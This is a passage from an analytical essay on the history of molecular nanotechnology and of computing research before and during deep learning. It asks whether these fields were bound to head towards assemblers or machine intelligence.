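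Freitas and Merkle also led the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose members have kept a list of technical challenges since 2001 and call it "almost certainly incomplete". Only one of its groups did experiments, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He doubted the approach would work but thought it worth testing. In 2008 he began trying to image the diamond surface clearly enough to tell whether a reaction had happened. After ten months his group had a few poor images. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and when the microscope's tip loses its shape, researchers have to move it to a metal sample for repair and then back.

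Moriarty's group switched to silicon, where it flipped atoms back and forth by pressing on them. This was mechanical control of chemical bonds, but it didn't build anything. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to be assembling complex structures with many tools in parallel by then.

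### What the field became

Most people who call themselves nanotechnologists have never worked on molecular assemblers. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2000 to fund and coordinate research, defines nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where unusual effects make new applications possible. This definition can include a transparent sunscreen if its particles are small enough. GiveWell points out that carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes also count as nanotechnology, although neither can build large objects by following a program.

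The definition brought together researchers who had little in common except the size of what they studied. Surface scientists examine how atoms are arranged on the surface of a solid. Semiconductor physicists want faster and smaller electronic devices. Supramolecular chemists design molecules that bind to each other through weak forces, and molecular biologists study machinery that cells have built. Mody writes that policy specialists, scientists and philosophers struggled to agree on what nanotechnology was, let alone on a shared vocabulary.

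The nanotechnology label did change what some researchers worked on. A government scientist told Mody that people growing thin films for electronics had spent decades trying to make them perfectly smooth, and had avoided any conditions that produced bumps. Once nanotechnology became fashionable, the bumps were called "ordered nanostructures", and researchers went back to the same conditions to make more of them. The field had given them a new goal, but it was to make interesting surfaces rather than a molecular assembler.

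Mody does find Drexler's influence elsewhere. Researchers have made nanoscale gears, trains and abacuses, and in 2000 one team attached a motor protein to a surface and used it to spin a tiny metal bar. Mody thinks that such demonstrations follow a more or less Drexlerian path, because they copy familiar machines and present each one as a part that could go into something more complex. This evidence is weak because a team can publish a device like the spinning bar without having to make it fit with other parts.

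Funding has not moved towards the molecular assembler either. According to The New Atlantis (2004), politicians in Washington believed they were investing in Drexler's vision when they supported nanotechnology. The federal initiative's budget for 2015 was more than $1.5 billion, yet GiveWell found no focused research effort aimed at atomically precise manufacturing, the broader name that Drexler now prefers. In 2013 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, two small organisations that promote the idea, had a combined revenue of about $816,000. Even if they had spent all of it on assemblers, that would have been less than a dollar for every $1,800 in the federal budget. The comparison is rough because the years differ and some of the federal money paid for research that might help indirectly.

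Britain made similar choices. In 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they knew of no funding agency that had supported research on Drexler's machines. Moriarty's diamond experiments were later a small exception. In 2008, Jones wrote in the comments on Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)* that Britain's research councils were preparing to invest another $60 million in nanomedicine.

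### Three successes with other aims

Some nanotechnologists have gained precise control over molecules without an assembler. Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology in the early 1980s to hold proteins in a regular lattice, so that he could work out their structure with X-rays. Strands of DNA stick together where their sequences match. A designer can therefore choose sequences that will bind in only one arrangement, mix the strands in salty water, heat them and let them assemble as they cool. In a version called DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape, such as a smiling face 100 nanometres wide.

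This comes close to what Drexler promised, in the sense that someone can design an object on a computer and then build it to within a few nanometres. But random thermal motion brings the strands together, and no machine positions them. The method also works only with DNA and what people can attach to it. Jones calls it digital control of matter "in a restricted domain".

Synthetic molecular motors have a similar history. Ben Feringa, who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made a molecule whose two halves meet at a carbon–carbon double bond. Light rotates one half around the bond into a strained position. Thermal motion then moves it into a more relaxed position, from which it can't easily return. Repeating both steps completes a full turn, always in the same direction.

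Kurzweil counted a 58-atom motor by Feringa as evidence that Drexler's designs were becoming real. It does show that a few dozen atoms can work as a motor, but it relies on thermal motion to complete each turn, whereas Drexler wanted stiff parts that thermal motion would disturb as little as possible. British chemists have even made a molecular arm that picks up a small molecule and releases it in another position. Like Feringa's motor, the arm works in solution, and the chemists control it by changing the acidity of the liquid.

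The third success is the covid vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech, which hundreds of millions of people have received. They contain messenger RNA, which gives cells the instructions for making a viral protein. Bare RNA would break down before it got inside a cell, so manufacturers wrap it in fatty molecules called lipids. They mix the two in a slightly acidic liquid, where some of the lipids become positively charged, cling to the negatively charged RNA and gather into particles about 100 nanometres across. After a cell takes in a particle, acid inside the cell charges the lipids again, which helps the RNA escape.

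Jones traces these particles to research on delivering cancer drugs. He calls them an approximation to the medical nanobots that Kurzweil hoped would repair the body from the bloodstream. They do one part of that job, delivery, without gears, computers or an assembler to build them.

Drexler can claim some of this work as progress. In his 2003 letters, he wrote that self-assembly could produce simple machines in solution, which people could then use to build stiffer and more precise ones. He listed protein engineering, supramolecular chemistry and several other fields as contributing. But he also wrote that molecular manufacturing "cannot be achieved by a collection of uncoordinated science projects". That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that each step would pay for itself. If the final machine needs a coordinated project, researchers in separate fields will not arrive at it by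 pursuing their own interests.

### Could an assembler work?

Drexler's letters are part of the best-known argument about the assembler, his exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for his part in discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. By 2001 he had decided that assemblers were impossible. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

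Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, doesn't hold every atom separately, and neither would an assembler. It would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms in each would stay bonded to their neighbours. Drexler was right about his own technical work on this point, so Smalley's original objection did not apply to it.

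Smalley then asked what the assembler would use instead. He argued that if it used enzymes, it would need water, and no living thing has used enzymes to make steel or a crystal of silicon. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. He somewhat overstated the need for water, because chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. But that discovery doesn't provide the tools for building a laser or a radio.

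Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors without water, and a machine that controlled the position of each molecule could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If one reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose another. Smalley's best argument, in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction but rarely the one you want, and that the reactions that work reliably this way may form "a very, very short list".

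The length of that list matters more than the argument about fingers. Drexler needs enough reliable reactions to build every part of a nanofactory, including the tools that perform the reactions. He had calculations for some of them but very few experiments. Smalley, who had experience in chemistry, had no proof that the list was short. Kurzweil sided with Drexler, arguing that if Smalley's criticism were correct, life itself would be impossible. This counters the argument about fingers but not Smalley's later one, because he had already agreed that enzymes can do precise chemistry.

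Congress then asked for an independent view, which a committee of the US National Research Council gave in a few pages of a longer 2006 review. According to GiveWell, the committee didn't identify a specific mistake in Drexler's calculations, but it found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate, efficiency or range of reactions that such a system would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theory. The committee also compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which have since been built, and to recent studies of space elevators, which haven't been built.

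In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, an American research organisation, published a technology roadmap for "productive nanosystems", molecular-scale systems that build precise structures under programmed control. Jones joined the roadmap's working group despite his doubts. In *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, the Foresight Institute offered the roadmap to readers who wondered whether future nanomachines would look more like living things or more like robots. It also acknowledged that diamond mechanosynthesis was "only in the very early stages of computer simulation". Nobody spent as much on this roadmap as chip companies had spent on theirs.

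Jones had already set out what a serious programme would have to examine. Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, which he wrote in 2005, gives the following problems and ways to investigate them:

| Problem | What could go wrong | Research that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Strained parts may rearrange themselves; some small diamond clusters acquire a graphite-like surface | Quantum-chemical calculations for particular parts |
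| Thermal noise | Parts constantly flex at room temperature, so they may not fit together | Simulations of whole mechanisms and the mountings that hold them |
| Friction | Moving parts lose energy as heat | Simulations of simple machines, checked against research on nanoscale friction |
| Motor | *Nanosystems* contains only a broad outline of an electric motor | A design that specifies every atom |
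| Sealed interior | The factory has to take in raw materials while excluding water and oxygen | A detailed design for a selective pump or valve |
| Route | Nobody knows how to get from today's tools to an assembler | Experiments with scanning probes, and a concrete plan for moving from soft machines to hard ones |

Several of these problems make each other worse. Friction produces heat, and heat makes an unstable part more likely to rearrange. The motor depends on electrons jumping across a gap, and the current falls exponentially as the gap widens, so even a small wobble changes the current a great deal. Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low.

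Cooling the factory from room temperature, about 300 kelvin, to the 77 kelvin of liquid nitrogen would only about halve its thermal vibrations, because their size is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature. Stiffer parts also vibrate less, and Drexler calculated that a stiff enough arm could hold its tip steady to within an atom's width. Jones accepted the calculation but doubted that a steady tip was enough when everything the arm was attached to would vibrate too.

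One supportive reader replied that a graphite-like surface might be useful, and another suggested that existing filters could purify the raw materials before they reached the nanofactory. Jones has never claimed that the assembler breaks a law of physics. In a passage from his book *Soft Machines* that the Foresight Institute quotes, he denied that it does but wrote that some advocates underestimate the problems.

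### Why was progress so slow?

In 2025 Jones sorted the explanations into three groups: political opposition, practical difficulty and a mistaken idea of what engineers should learn from cells.

Many of Drexler's supporters favour the political explanation. The Foresight Institute says that Smalley was the leading scientific spokesman for the National Nanotechnology Initiative and attacked assemblers because public fear of them threatened the initiative's funding. Baum also reports that Smalley worried about public support. Mody describes a "ritual expulsion" of Drexler by researchers who wanted their field to look respectable. All this probably discouraged American scientists from working on assemblers.

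The American dispute can't easily explain the lack of progress elsewhere. Jones points out that it didn't bind other countries, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to advance a scientific career. He asks why nobody in China has built an assembler if building one is easy. This is a good argument against the idea that politics suppressed an easy invention, but a weaker one if the invention was difficult, because an ambitious young chemist can't run a project that needs hundreds of people.

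The practical explanation has more direct evidence. Moriarty's group had funding, skill and a willing collaborator in Freitas, but couldn't get a clear picture of the surface it hoped to build on. One failed attempt doesn't show that the problem is insoluble, but the group failed at the first stage, before anyone could find out whether the later ones were harder. Jones wrote in 2025 that he had seen little progress on his six challenges since 2005.

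The third explanation concerns the best evidence for assemblers, the machinery of living cells. At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, which Moriarty helped to publish, one speaker called this machinery a "tremendous existence proof" of radical nanotechnology, then asked whether it proved that Drexler's version would work. Jones thinks it doesn't. To something the size of a protein, water is as thick as treacle, nearby surfaces stick together, and water molecules constantly collide with it. Cells use these conditions, whereas a rigid gearbox has to resist them. The parts of a cell find each other by drifting about, and its proteins work by changing shape.

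Jones's argument explains rather well why DNA origami, Feringa's motors and lipid particles succeeded. But it can't by itself rule out Drexler's nanofactory, which he proposed to run in a near vacuum, where the viscosity of water isn't a problem. Both men expect soft, biological methods to make the best start. Drexler told GiveWell that engineers could then add mechanical conveyors to a system in liquid and gradually reduce the liquid. Jones thinks the liquid and near-vacuum environments are incompatible and sees no obvious path between them.

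Soft nanotechnology has more successes partly because far more people have worked on it. Jones said in 2005 that few scientists applied for money to study assemblers because few thought such machines had "the remotest chance of working". The shortage of research was sensible if those scientists were right, but it helped keep them from finding out if they were wrong.

Advocates argue that nobody has given the assembler a proper trial. Freitas and Merkle called for a focused, well-funded project in the spirit of the Apollo and Manhattan programmes. Even Jones was willing to fund a smaller test. Asked about a hypothetical $50 million proposal, he said he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies and review the results after two years. He later told GiveWell that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is around 1% of what the National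 Nanotechnology Initiative would spend in a decade at its 2015 rate.

The advocates are right that few people have tried to build an assembler, so the lack of one doesn't show that it is impossible. But this also undermines the claim that research was bound to reach the assembler. Governments spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology and scientists in dozens of countries worked on it for decades, yet almost none of them chose this goal.

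Freitas and Merkle draw a comparison with Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s. They believe he could have built a practical computer from electrical relays, which already existed, but nobody did so for about a century. They tell the story to urge people not to miss another opportunity, but it also shows that a valuable machine can be within reach for a long time without anyone building it.

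In a forecast that he reproduced on Soft Machines around 2010, Jones instead expected nanotechnology to bring very cheap solar cells, better treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's, and computers everywhere. Solar power did become very cheap, but mainly because manufacturers improved ordinary silicon panels and made them in enormous numbers. His forecast shows that people who doubt that technology has one built-in destination can also be wrong about the alternatives.

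### Could AI change the picture?

Some enthusiasts now count on AGI to deliver molecular nanotechnology. Jones argues that this would be plausible if politics had been the only obstacle, but that if engineers have drawn the wrong lessons from biology, "it's not clear that AI will help".

He may be too pessimistic about part of the problem. Five of the six challenges on his list call mostly for calculations, simulations or detailed designs. AI can speed up this work, and it can be done without building any parts. The answers might well discourage supporters of assemblers, but even if an AI found every proposed bearing to be unstable, that would be progress on whether assemblers are possible.

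Building a molecular assembler would still require experiments. Exact quantum calculations are impossibly slow for all but the smallest systems, so researchers use approximations and have to check them against real materials. A person or robot also has to prepare the diamond and repair the tip. Software can already help recognise a damaged tip, and automated laboratories could run more experiments than Moriarty's group did. The time saved would depend on how often experiments fail for reasons the simulations left out.

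So far AI has helped the soft route most. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers who used computers to design new proteins and predict the shapes of existing ones. The prediction software was trained on well over a hundred thousand protein structures that scientists had determined experimentally. No comparable collection of successful mechanosynthetic reactions exists. Better protein design could still advance Drexler's plan, since he proposed engineered proteins as a first step in 1981. It could also give people the drugs, catalysts and materials they want without the later steps.

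## Did computing research before deep learning head towards machine intelligence?

Some computing research before deep learning (the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, which came to dominate AI after 2012) aimed at machine intelligence. Unlike the molecular assembler, machine intelligence attracted major funding. Japan and the United States both ran large programmes to achieve it in the 1980s, but neither succeeded. Most other computing research had different aims, and the steadiest progress came from companies that wanted to sell more chips.

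### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. It set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and computer manufacturers lent it staff. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers.

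ICOT based its whole design on the idea, set out in its *Aim of the Project*, that the core of future computing would be logical inference from stores of knowledge. It therefore chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, a computer given a list of everyone's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent can list all the grandparents. ICOT built special computers to run such programs, first with one processor and later with many working in parallel.

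Much of the FGCS project worked as engineering. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it an outstanding success because it had shown that logic could be a single framework for machines and software, and that parallel processing made programs much faster. Bibel was sympathetic to the project, having shared the vision of one of its leaders since 1979 and lectured at its first conference. A computer can also meet both of his criteria without being intelligent or commercially successful.

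Logic programming and parallel hardware fitted together less well than the plan implied. Prolog, the best-known logic language, searches for answers by trying one alternative and backing up if it fails. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so a program in ICOT's parallel language, KL1, picks an alternative and never goes back. Programmers who wanted a search had to write it themselves. ICOT made the hardware fast partly by giving up built-in search, a feature that made logic programming attractive for AI.

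The special hardware also had to compete with ordinary computers, which manufacturers sold in huge numbers and could afford to keep improving. Logic programs soon ran well enough on standard workstations. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 New York Times article that called the project Japan's "lost generation", lists one lasting benefit: the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

### Strategic Computing

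Alarm in the US Congress over the Japanese project helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for ambitious research, get money for its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to the programme's main history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). The planned machines would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person.

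Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the programme as a pyramid. Shared facilities for making chips and testing ideas were at the bottom. The layers above were, in order, microelectronics, computer architecture (the way processors and memory work together), AI software and machine intelligence. Each layer would supply the one above.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted something easier to sell to politicians. He promised a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the navy manage battles. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought it foolish to specify such applications in advance, because nobody could tell what the research would produce. The official plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, but nobody reconciled them.

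The most important missing part was a general-purpose expert system. An expert system applies rules that its builders have collected from specialists, such as "if the engine is hot and the coolant is low, suspect a leak". DARPA wanted a package that people could fill with rules about any subject. It planned for a system with 30,000 rules, with the computer applying 12,000 a second, and hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to write the software.

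Teknowledge tried to make different reasoning programs work together regardless of which computers they ran on. Its research director concluded that, for the time being, human developers would have to supply the intelligence needed to connect them. The company had written its product in LISP, the favourite language of AI researchers, but General Motors, one of its main investors, insisted on the more common C. At IntelliCorp, the chief researcher left in 1987, and the others worked on their own pieces of the system, but nobody made the pieces connect. By 1990 DARPA had stopped supporting both efforts.

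The new computers were also poorly suited to the AI of the time. DARPA helped make massively parallel computers practical, most famously the Connection Machine, which split a job among thousands of simple processors. That works well when the pieces don't have to wait for each other, but most of the step-by-step reasoning that AI researchers then wanted to run did not divide that way. In 1991 DARPA put software and hardware in separate offices, and the hardware office pursued a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. The goal shifted from machine intelligence to scientific problems that suited parallel machines.

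Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to give the programme a management scheme. Kahn, Cooper and the manager who was supposed to combine their approaches all left within months of each other in 1985, and budget cuts followed. Better management would probably have helped, but the plan also required people to design each part around other parts that did not yet exist, without knowing which would work. For example, a team building a vehicle that depends on computer vision can't wait for the vision research and also keep to a timetable.

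Some parts of Strategic Computing did well. The navy got two useful planning systems, and a program for scheduling military transport helped in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA cancelled the army's vehicle, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University went on developing their own. They ran one version from a laptop that had not come from Strategic Computing.

Each government funded research because it feared that the other would gain an advantage, as Vinge and Drexler would expect. The funding did not produce machine intelligence, and when that goal proved too hard, DARPA moved its money to a different one that looked achievable.

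### AI becomes several subjects

By the time Strategic Computing began, AI had divided into specialities. The proposal for the field's founding workshop, held at Dartmouth College in 1956, conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Researchers then found that getting a computer to recognise a word had little in common with getting it to prove a theorem or recognise a chair. Groups working on speech, language, vision, planning and robotics each developed their own methods and standards of success.

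The speech researchers in DARPA's programme divided English into 48 sounds plus silence. Their software used statistics to estimate which sounds a recording contained, then used the neighbouring words to choose between possible spellings. "Turn right" is much more common than "turn write", so the software could choose "right" without any information about directions. By the end of the programme, such systems could recognise a vocabulary of 10,000 words in continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise. Work on written language also met or exceeded its targets.

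Progress in computer vision was disappointing. Researchers tried to recover solid objects from cues such as edges, shading and texture, but found no method that reliably combined millions of measurements into a coherent picture. Statistics about neighbouring words, used in language processing, did not help with visual tasks such as finding the edge of a road.

Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the division reflected the nature of the subject. He argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for particular jobs, and that AI had not yet found "any unifying principles of self organization". In his view, researchers might have to build many separate systems, each imitating one kind of reasoning.

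The specialities did borrow from each other. Expert-system researchers took the "blackboard", a shared workspace where several programs post partial results, from an earlier speech project, and speech researchers used methods for reasoning about uncertainty that came from expert systems. So work on narrow problems could have been a route to general intelligence. But most teams were funded to meet narrow targets, such as those for speech, which they could do without making any progress towards general intelligence. Researchers could even drop it as an aim and still have successful careers in AI.

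### How an observation became a plan

Moore's law is probably the determinist's best example, because chips improved so regularly for so long. It began in 1965, when *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, then at the chip company Fairchild, to predict the industry's next ten years. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes his recollection that he took his "few data points", the largest a circuit of 50 to 60 components, and extended the curve. He first expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years.

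The trend continued for both physical and economic reasons. Smaller transistors were cheaper, and for decades they also switched faster and used less power. As The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* explains, better chips attracted more buyers, and manufacturers spent the proceeds on making the next chips smaller.

As chips grew more complicated, this became difficult to organise. A manufacturer can't make smaller transistors until other companies have developed the right lenses, light sources, chemicals and design software. Each supplier has to start years ahead, and will lose money if the rest are late. American chip companies therefore drew up a joint roadmap in the early 1990s, and companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined what became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The experts who wrote it worked out what every part of the process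 would have to achieve each year for the trend to continue, and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that researchers could see where to concentrate.

The steady trend that Kurzweil extended into the future was therefore partly the result of companies following a schedule. But the trend was already more than 25 years old when the roadmap began, and agreeing on a target isn't enough to make transistors shrink. The molecular assembler also had a roadmap, but no paying customers at each step. Chip companies had a technology that improved as it shrank, buyers for every improvement, and a way to coordinate. If any of these had been missing, progress would probably have been slower or more erratic.

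By 2016 chipmakers were abandoning their shared roadmap. A leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion. HEXUS, a technology news site, reported that the number of companies making the most advanced chips had fallen from 19 in 2001 to four, and that these four competed fiercely and preferred their own roadmaps. The last shared roadmap appeared that year. According to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016), it predicted that shrinking transistors further would no longer be worth the cost by 2021, though companies could still fit more onto a chip by stacking them in layers.

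The prediction was too pessimistic. Manufacturers have introduced denser generations of chips since 2021, although each costs more to develop than the last. But the end of the shared roadmap changed how the industry set its goals. Its successor, the IRDS (2016), started from what different customers needed. Large computers needed more performance without more heat, phones needed more performance from the same battery, and small wireless sensors needed to waste as little current as possible. An engineer can't optimise one design for all of these needs.

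### Chips for different jobs

A general-purpose processor can run almost any program, while a specialised one handles fewer tasks but does them faster or with less energy. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that computing was splitting into specialised fields because general-purpose chips were improving more slowly. The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10% a year after 2008.

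Suppose a company designs a special chip ten times as fast as current general-purpose chips. If general-purpose chips get 48% faster each year, they catch up in about six years, which may be too soon for the company to recover its costs. At 10% a year they need more than 24 years, which makes the same special chip a much better investment.

Google built a custom processor for its AI software. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) reports that experts estimated the processor's fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars, and that Google claimed a gain equal to seven years of Moore's law. That is about elevenfold, assuming a doubling every two years.

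Thompson and Spanuth expected users to divide into a fast lane and a slow lane. Jobs that consist of many similar calculations and can tolerate low precision would get specialised chips. Jobs that don't fit this pattern, or have too few customers, would stay on general-purpose chips. General-purpose chips would then improve even more slowly, because the departing customers had been helping to pay for them. They also expected specialised chips to use older manufacturing methods and stay in service longer, which would leave less money for advanced factories.

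Demand for AI has confirmed the predicted split between kinds of chips, but so far not the predicted shortage of money. Nvidia, which began by making graphics chips for games, earned about 88% of its revenue from data centres in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and its sales have grown a lot since. Amazon and Microsoft have followed Google in designing their own AI chips. These chips use advanced manufacturing, and Nvidia now aims to release a new generation every year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, also makes processors for phones and ordinary computers in its advanced factories, so AI customers are helping to pay for manufacturing methods that other customers use.

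AI companies are also changing what the chips do well. Climate simulations often need numbers with 64 binary digits (bits), whereas AI software can work with eight or even four. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip, from 2025, performs far fewer 64-bit calculations a second than the company's main AI chip of 2022. Much chip research is now aimed at AI, but that shift came when AI companies became the biggest customers.

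### What other researchers wanted

For most of the half-century before deep learning, computing research served purposes other than machine intelligence. The first electronic computers calculated the paths of artillery shells and broke codes. In 1970 Edgar Codd of IBM proposed the relational database, which keeps information in linked tables so that people can retrieve it without knowing where the computer stores it. A bank judges its database by whether the balances are correct, so making the database creative would not help.

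Cryptographers needed some calculations to remain too hard for anyone to finish, which fits poorly with the idea that computing research was heading towards ever more powerful machines. Modern methods for sending secrets over an open line, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, depend on that difficulty, and faster computers force cryptographers to use longer keys.

Graphics researchers wanted convincing pictures, and the film and games industries paid for much of their work. Other scientists used computers to forecast weather or design aircraft. Network researchers wanted computers to exchange data reliably, and DARPA left their work out of Strategic Computing until the late 1980s. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with almost no money while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. Berners-Lee wanted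 to help physicists share documents, but the web later supplied much of the text and many of the pictures that AI companies use for training.

These examples refute the claim that all computing research was heading for machine intelligence. Even in the United States during Strategic Computing, funding for that goal was small compared with what the chip industry spent to serve its ordinary customers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories between 2008 and 2017, according to Thompson and Spanuth. DARPA's programme cost roughly half of one per cent of that, though the decades differ and the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

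### Did cheap computing help anyway?

A determinist can accept all this and reply that intentions don't matter. Accountants, gamers and weather forecasters all paid for faster computers, and AI needed faster computers. On this view, the planned programmes failed because they came too early. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern similarly suggests that the bottlenecks may have been insurmountable and that the time was "not yet ripe" for many of the goals.

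Part of this reply is well supported. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that processors became about 400,000 times more powerful after 1971, and they argue that deep learning would not have advanced without faster hardware. Like petrol engines before the aeroplane, computers had many other uses, so their development didn't depend on any one group of enthusiasts. This made machine intelligence more likely to arrive eventually than if AI researchers had needed to pay for all the hardware themselves.

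But cheap computing was an input to nearly everything, including cryptography, which it also made harder. AI's use of it therefore doesn't show that computing was heading towards AI. The reply also leaves out that the growth of computing power depended on customers, investment and a deliberate roadmap. If people had bought fewer computers for offices and games, the hardware that AI needed might have taken much longer to arrive.

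Faster computers would not have solved every problem in the old programmes, either. Someone still had to collect the rules for an expert system, decide what to do when they conflicted, and keep them up to date. Speech recognition and self-driving vehicles eventually far exceeded DARPA's targets, but largely because engineers turned to systems that learn from examples, which need a lot of data as well as computing power.

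"Not yet ripe" is also too easy an explanation to give after a failure. Strategic Computing named a figure in advance, ten billion instructions a second. Ordinary desktop processors reached about that speed in the mid-2000s, but they could not see, hear, speak and think like a person. Determinists may answer that the figure was too low, and they are probably right. But unless they give a reason for the new figure, they can blame any failure on slow computers and say that any success came at exactly the right time.

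## Does the recent success of general-purpose AI show that computing was always heading there?

General-purpose AI systems now write software, translate documents, prove theorems and describe photographs, tasks that separate research groups worked on forty years ago. This is the best evidence determinists have. It shows that machines with broad abilities could be built, and that one family of methods can solve problems researchers had treated as unrelated. It is much weaker evidence that computing was always heading there, because the people who built these systems shared hardware, tests, ideas and often funders, and some of what brought them together had little to do with machine intelligence.

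### How one family of methods took over

The leading systems are all deep neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training software compares the network's answer with the right one, uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After millions of repetitions, the network can often handle examples that were not in its training data.

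Most of these ideas are old. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and notes that by 1989 researchers had combined it with a type of network suited to images. Most researchers then neglected deep networks for about two more decades, which Hooker blames largely on hardware. Training a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which is fast only if a machine does many simple multiplications at once. Ordinary processors work through instructions more or less in sequence and fetch numbers from memory along a single channel. The parallel computers of the 1980s might have helped, but Hooker points out that the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation computers were designed for logic-based AI.

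The hardware that worked for neural networks came from video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the colours of many pixels at once, using arithmetic similar to a neural network's. Researchers began training networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

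Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She admits it is hard to know how a losing idea would have done on other machines. Neural networks are an awkward example of pure luck, because they won soon after they got suitable hardware, which suggests they had been promising all along, though demand from gamers strongly influenced when that hardware became available.

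Shared tests made the advantage of deep networks obvious. In the ImageNet competition, every team's software had to name the objects in the same photographs. In 2012, the top five guesses of a deep network trained on two gaming GPUs left out the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, almost all the serious entrants had switched to deep networks.

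*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises a more critical view of such tests, held by the researchers Bernard Koch and David Peterson. Several rivals to deep learning, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that measure little except accuracy, since engineers can usually make deep learning more accurate by building bigger models. If a record score is the only way to publish well, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Benchmarks that also rewarded learning from a few examples, or explaining each answer, might have kept more methods in use.

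In 2017, Google researchers who wanted better machine translation introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, so no step could start until the previous one had finished. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other to determine which words matter for understanding which. It does this in one large batch of multiplications, which suits GPUs very well. The design soon proved useful for images, sound and protein structures, so groups that had used different tools began to use the same one.

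Transformers also improved predictably with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error in predicting the next word was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing used to train it. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11%. This is a small gain for much more money, but companies could estimate it before spending. Larger models also became better at many tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

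In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general lesson from research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that researchers in these fields kept building their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, but that general methods eventually outperformed those programs by making better use of growing computing power.

Sutton's pattern is stronger evidence of convergence than any single company's success, because specialists in each field had their own tests and reason to hope that their own methods would win. The pattern isn't specific to neural networks, though, since the general method that won at chess was search, while learning won in speech and vision. The fields also weren't fully independent, because some neural network researchers worked on both speech and vision. All of the fields relied on computing power getting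 cheaper, and other customers had mostly paid for that improvement.

### How far has research narrowed?

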